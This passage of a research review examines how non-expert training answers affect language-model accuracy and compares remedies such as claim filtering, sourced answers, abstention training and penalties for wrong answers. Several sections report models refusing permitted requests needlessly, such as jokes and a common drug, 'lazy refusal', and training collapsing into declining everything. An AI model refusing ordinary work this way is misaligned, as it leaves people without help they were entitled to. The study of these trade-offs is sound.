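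A contractor's honest mistakes are therefore unlikely to make a model malicious, but the same explanation predicts a different problem. If the demonstrations read like the work of someone who knows little medicine and answers anyway, the model may imitate such a person and give a layperson's answers to medical questions that no contractor wrote about. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, models lost accuracy after learning student misconceptions. This fits the prediction, but the misconceptions could also have interfered with the models' knowledge directly.

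## Trials of remedies

Checking every contractor's answer against a reliable source is expensive, and specialists make mistakes too. Several teams have therefore used the base model to decide which claims in an answer to keep. Others leave the answers mostly unchanged and teach the model to decline to answer, or penalize it later for being wrong. Most of these methods make a model more accurate partly by making it answer less.

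### Keeping what the base model can recall

Becker and colleagues used a method they call Recall Rewrite to remove claims that the base model Qwen 3 4B could not recall from 3,468 crowd-written answers in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. GPT-5 mini picked out the 62% of claims that call for knowledge and wrote several questions about each. Qwen answered the questions from memory, and GPT-5 mini judged whether the replies supported or contradicted each claim. GPT-5 mini then rewrote every answer without the claims that had failed their recall test, or wrote a refusal instead if it judged that too little was left.

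The test requires support on two questions because a single question may reveal the answer. It allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers.

The method removed about a fifth of the claims that call for knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals, for $43.98 in fees. Some of the claims it removed were true. One volunteer wrote that adult groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. All ten of Qwen's replies contradicted this, so the new answer says only that they eat a modest amount. Another volunteer traced some lyrics to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. All ten replies gave U2's "Beautiful Day" instead, and the answer became a refusal.

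Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with two earlier methods. The first, from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), replaces human answers to factual prompts with the base model's own. The second, a variant of UNIT from *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), removes the quarter of claims that the model is least certain of, judging by the probabilities it gives their wording.

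All the models then answered 500 prompts from WildHalu, which asks about real people, places and products, and wrote 500 short biographies. A program split their answers into claims and checked each one against Google results or Wikipedia:

| Training answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: declined | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: declined | Supported claims in all biographies |
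|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| Model's own (FLAME) | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| Uncertain claims removed (UNIT) | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but its model declined to write half of the biographies and gave about half as many supported claims in total as the ordinary model. On the 248 people both models wrote about, about 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 36% over all 500. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point gain on biographies came from declining to write about people the model knew little about, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the others. The Recall Rewrite model's biographies of those 248 people were also shorter, averaging 10.3 true claims instead of 14.7 and 8.0 false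 ones instead of 15.6.

Most of the refusals were justified, since fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims had been true for 224 of the 252 people. On WildHalu, the model refused needlessly more often. For example, it declined to describe Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and opinions. GPT-5 mini had turned some answers to such requests into refusals, including one to "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model evidently learned from them.

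The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the results. When Becker and colleagues cut them from 302 to 100 and kept the same recall test, the model declined to write only 66 biographies, and the share of its claims that were supported fell to 43.9%. That share is slightly below the one for UNIT, whose model made many more supported claims in total.

A second base model, OLMo 3 7B, improved from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. OLMo's developers released a version of their own assistant after each stage of training, and the final version, after reinforcement learning, scored 78.5% on WildHalu and 51.8% on biographies. This suggests that later training can achieve a similar gain without filtering the demonstrations, though the comparison isn't controlled because the developers used different and much larger training data.

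### Known and unknown claims in otherwise similar answers

Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, since it shortens answers, rewords them and adds refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled trial, in which every training set had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied only the share of known claims among those that call for knowledge:

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: declined |
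|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The fully known set scored best, and the other two scored almost the same as each other. If each unknown claim added a similar amount of harm, the 50% set should have scored roughly midway between the other two.

The refusals suggest an untested explanation. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, yet one declined 214 biographies and the others hardly any. In the fully known set, the model could recall the facts in every answer, so missing knowledge was a fairly good sign that it should decline. In the other sets, that sign was unreliable because many answers also stated things the model couldn't recall.

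Even the model trained on answers with no known claims scored slightly higher than the one trained on the original answers, in which about 79% of the claims were known. The refusals, the shorter answers or GPT-5 mini's wording may have helped. How often a model is wrong therefore doesn't depend only on the amount of unfamiliar material.

The recall test doesn't check whether a claim is true, so the method may remove volunteers' errors along with unfamiliar truths, and some of its benefit may come from removing the errors. Fact-checking the 8,199 removed claims, putting the true ones back and training again would test this inference. A popular misconception that both the volunteer and the base model have picked up would still pass the recall test, because the claim counts as known.

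### The model's own answers

Lin and colleagues got better results from FLAME than Becker and colleagues did. Lin's group trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts. When people had written all the answers, 44.7% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct. When the base model's own answers replaced the human ones on factual prompts, 49.5% were correct. Errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

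The method may have failed on Qwen 3 4B because the model is smaller. A small model's own answers contain more mistakes, and FLAME trains the model on them unchecked. Becker and colleagues also tried having the small model write longer answers, then removing every claim that Wikipedia didn't support before training on them. This raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 42.3%, compared with 34.0% for FLAME. FLAME's original result is probably a better guide for frontier models, whose knowledge now often exceeds the contractor's.

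Human answers were still useful on the other prompts. A version of Lin and colleagues' model that learned only from its own answers was slightly worse at following instructions. People may therefore still be good at showing a model how to write a story or handle an awkward request, even when the company doesn't need them to supply facts.

### Marking the doubtful claims

Wu and colleagues found that removing uncertain claims from the training answers made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful but less helpful, because the removed details were often what made an answer useful. Their full method, UNIT, keeps the whole answer and adds a closing section that lists the claims the base model was uncertain about, so that the model learns to write such a list itself.

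The lists were nearly useless for finding errors. Wu and colleagues measured how well the model flagged false claims without flagging true ones, and it scored between 50.5% and 54.7%, where guessing scores 50%. It was better at flagging claims that were uncertain according to its own probabilities, usually scoring between 59% and 72%, so it had learned to report its uncertainty to some extent. But that uncertainty is a poor guide to what is false, since using it with the best possible cutoff would have identified false claims with an accuracy of only about 62%.

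In these trials, the researchers tested the model to work out where its answers should express doubt. None of the trials tested hedges that writers had included because they were unsure.

### Answers written with sources

A contractor who may consult a source can write the right dose of corvadine, but the model trained on that answer may still not know the dose. Lin and colleagues tested training on sourced answers, using biographies written by Llama 2 7B. With access to retrieved documents, the base model got 55.4% of its facts right, compared with 39.1% from memory. They then trained one copy on the biographies written with retrieved documents and another on those written from memory, and had both write from memory. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate, getting 35.7% of its facts right compared with 37.9% for the other.

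Preference training made the gap much larger. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the sourced biographies to its own, 23.5% of its facts were correct. When they trained it to prefer its own more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones, 41.6% were correct. The model apparently learned from the sourced text to include details that it could not look up.

Giving writers sources works better if the model can use them too. For WebGPT in 2021, OpenAI gave contractors a text-only web browser and had them collect quotations to support their answers. It then trained GPT-3 to search and quote in the same way. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, although that version also used a reward model to choose among many candidate answers. GPT-3 copied the contractors' way of finding facts, so it mattered less whether the contractors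 already knew the facts or the model had already learned them.

### Teaching a model to decline

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) added a statement of confidence to each training answer. The base model first answered every training question once. If its answer matched the reference answer, the researchers added "I am sure" after the reference answer, and otherwise "I am unsure". After training, they measured how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. For LLaMA 13B, the score on MMLU subjects left out of the training rose from 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning to 77.4. But on another set of unfamiliar question types, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 78.1 to 74.6.

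R-Tuning depends on correct reference answers. If the model correctly gives the dose of corvadine as 20 mg but a contractor has written 200 mg, the training text becomes "200 mg. I am unsure." This trains the model to give the wrong dose and to express doubt where its answer was right. A variant avoids the misplaced doubt by asking the model each question ten times and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. It generally ranked answers better than the original, but the training text would still contain the wrong dose.

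Meta removed the contractor from this step for Llama 3 in 2024. The model wrote a question about a passage from its original training text and then answered it several times. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong when compared with the passage, the model wrote a refusal, which Meta used as a training answer. This method did not require anyone to know the subject, but a mistake in the passage would go unnoticed.

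It is important to test the same model that will be trained. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B each answer trivia questions, then replaced each model's wrong answers with "I don't know". They trained the 7B model on each set. It gave 125% more wrong answers on average when trained on the 13B model's set than on its own, even though the 13B model's set contained no wrong answers.

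Across the five versions of each model that Wee and Baghdadi tested, training the 7B model on the 13B model's set led to a total of 3,935 more right answers and 3,937 more wrong ones. The 7B model had learned to attempt questions that the 13B model could answer, and it got about half of the extra ones right. Whether that is a loss depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The same should happen on a larger scale when contractors know more than the model, even if they admit exactly what they don't know.

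The main drawback of teaching a model to decline is that it also declines questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that can draw on both retrieved documents and their own memory. After fine-tuning for abstention, one 3-billion-parameter model declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted was 52.2%, barely above the 50.3% before fine-tuning. If it had learned to pick out the questions it knew, its accuracy should have risen clearly. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between answering and declining without improving that trade-off.

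It is also unclear how well declining transfers to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a general skill that does transfer, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which it transferred poorly between subjects. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) likewise describes models that are too cautious or still too ready to invent answers after this training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested a related method, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for declining questions that left out necessary information and naming what was missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. This method would help with questions like the underspecified ones in the physics benchmarks, but not with a clear question about an unfamiliar drug.

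### Rewards that make wrong answers costly

Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know", and several teams have since trained models that way. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

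$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

The expected reward for answering is above zero when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4, for example, makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and changes the reward for declining instead. If that reward is 0.5, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

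The simplest version, with a penalty of 1, has had some success. *TruthRL* (2025) used a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with an above-average reward. When the reward distinguished only right answers from everything else, the model soon almost stopped declining. This happened because declining scores below average if any sampled answer is right, and the same as inventing an answer if none is. When a third level of reward distinguished declining from answering wrongly, the model kept declining some questions.

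*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen 3 8B with a reward that favors admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. The model had rarely declined to answer before. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its earlier value.

The same kind of reward can also teach a model to decline everything. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard question, and seven are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is −0.875, so training reinforces the answer that declined, and it does so on every question where no sample is right. *KARL* (2026) reports that this happened so often early in training that its model stopped answering before it could discover which questions it could get right. Once all eight samples decline, they get the same reward, so the model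 learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, whose calculation shows which behavior scores best but not that training will reach it.

One remedy is to make the reward for declining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, rewards declining more when the model has little chance of answering the question. It also includes an adjustment to discourage what it calls "lazy refusal", since declining is much easier than a multi-step search.

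Training with rewards can undo a habit of bluffing that a model learned from its demonstrations. But it requires a way to check which answers are right, usually a list of reference answers or a collection of documents. If a contractor who doesn't know medicine writes the wrong dose in the reference answers, a model that correctly says 20 mg loses a point. The company therefore still needs someone who knows the dose, but for the reference answers instead of the demonstrations.

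### Skipping questions and discounting unreliable writers

The nearest evidence on letting people skip questions comes from labels in medical texts. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) used summaries of clinical trials in which crowd workers had marked the phrases describing the patients, treatments and results. They trained a model to predict which sentences the workers would find hard. Leaving out the hardest 4% to 6% of sentences slightly improved a system trained on the rest, so the workers' labels on those sentences had evidently made the training data worse. Leaving out more did not help further.

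Sending the hard sentences to medical experts worked better than sending them the same number of random ones. This supports the Gemini rater who objected to losing the right to skip tasks because skipped tasks could go to someone better. But a program chose the sentences in this study, and people who choose for themselves will skip only what they notice they don't understand.

A company can also keep every answer and give less weight to unreliable writers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each person's reliability β during training, from the labels alone. They treat a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among *K* options:

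$$P(\text{label}) = \beta\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

Suppose there are four options and the model gives someone's label a probability of 5%. The label affects the model about 64% as strongly as in ordinary training if that person's β is 0.9, but only 2% as strongly if it is 0.1, because the method then treats the label as almost certainly a guess. People whose labels often disagree with what the model has learned from everyone end up with a low β.

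Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this remedy on real crowd labels of whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, using the most and the least reliable workers. With one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% for a model of 250 million parameters. Demonstrations also usually come one per prompt, which rules out a majority vote. In simulations with one reliable worker and two poor ones, the largest model gained 17 points when the poor workers guessed at random, but only 5 when each consistently made the same kind of error.

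The method requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't yet apply to written answers. It also works for contractors only if it estimates their reliability separately for each subject, since a pharmacist may be unreliable on contract law. Ghiasvand and colleagues have a version that estimates reliability separately for each task. Any such method requires a record of who wrote each answer, which a company could easily keep.

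### Expert and lay answers compared

The most direct test of the effect of incompetent demonstrations would compare models trained on expert-written and non-expert-written answers to the same prompts, but no such experiment seems to have been published. *ExpertQA* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning models on expert-curated answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.300 to 0.362 for Llama 2 7B and fell from 0.358 to 0.351 for Vicuna 7B. Without a matching set of lay answers, these figures don't isolate the effect of expertise.

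Studies comparing expert and crowd labels disagree. Yang and colleagues found that experts' labels were better, and that a system could reach similar performance with far fewer of them. The crowd workers' labels were mostly right, but they missed a lot. Adding many crowd labels to a small set of expert ones improved the system further. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) trained classifiers on crowd and expert judgments of medical sentences. According to Yang and colleagues, a related study by the research group behind that paper found no clear advantage for experts. They suggest that their own task was harder and that their experts, who had advanced medical degrees, were better qualified than the medical students who served as experts in the earlier work.

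Expertise probably matters more as the task gets harder, but labeling a text involves much less than writing an answer. Someone marking a phrase doesn't have to recall a dose from memory and can't teach a model to sound certain. A direct comparison would have pharmacists and laypeople answer the same questions about drugs, then have a model reword both sets of answers so that differences in style don't affect the result.

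### Which remedy fits which case

The remedies differ mainly in what they do when the writer is wrong, when the model lacks the fact, and when both are true. The entries below follow from how each method works, since most of the trials didn't separate these cases:

| Remedy | Writer wrong, model knows | Writer right, model doesn't know | Writer wrong, model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only claims the model recalls | Removes the error | Removes a true fact | Usually removes the error |
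| Use the model's own answer | Usually restores the fact | Replaces the fact with a guess | Replaces one guess with another |
| Give the writer sources | Corrects the error | Doesn't help | Corrects the error, but the fact is still new to the model |
| Add "unsure" where model and writer differ | Teaches doubt about a known fact | Marks real doubt | Marks real doubt |
| Penalize wrong answers, with reliable checking | Favors the right answer | Favors declining | Favors declining |
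| Discount unreliable writers | Weakens the error | Doesn't help | Weakens the error |

Hiring an expert has much the same effect as giving the writer sources. Self-distillation and parameter freezing preserve the model's existing knowledge, so they help mainly when a demonstration contains information that is new to the model.

A writer's misconception is harder to catch when the base model's own answers contain it too. Any remedy that relies on the model's knowledge will then leave the misconception in place or reinforce it. Finding it would require a check against something independent of both the writer and the model, such as a reliable source.
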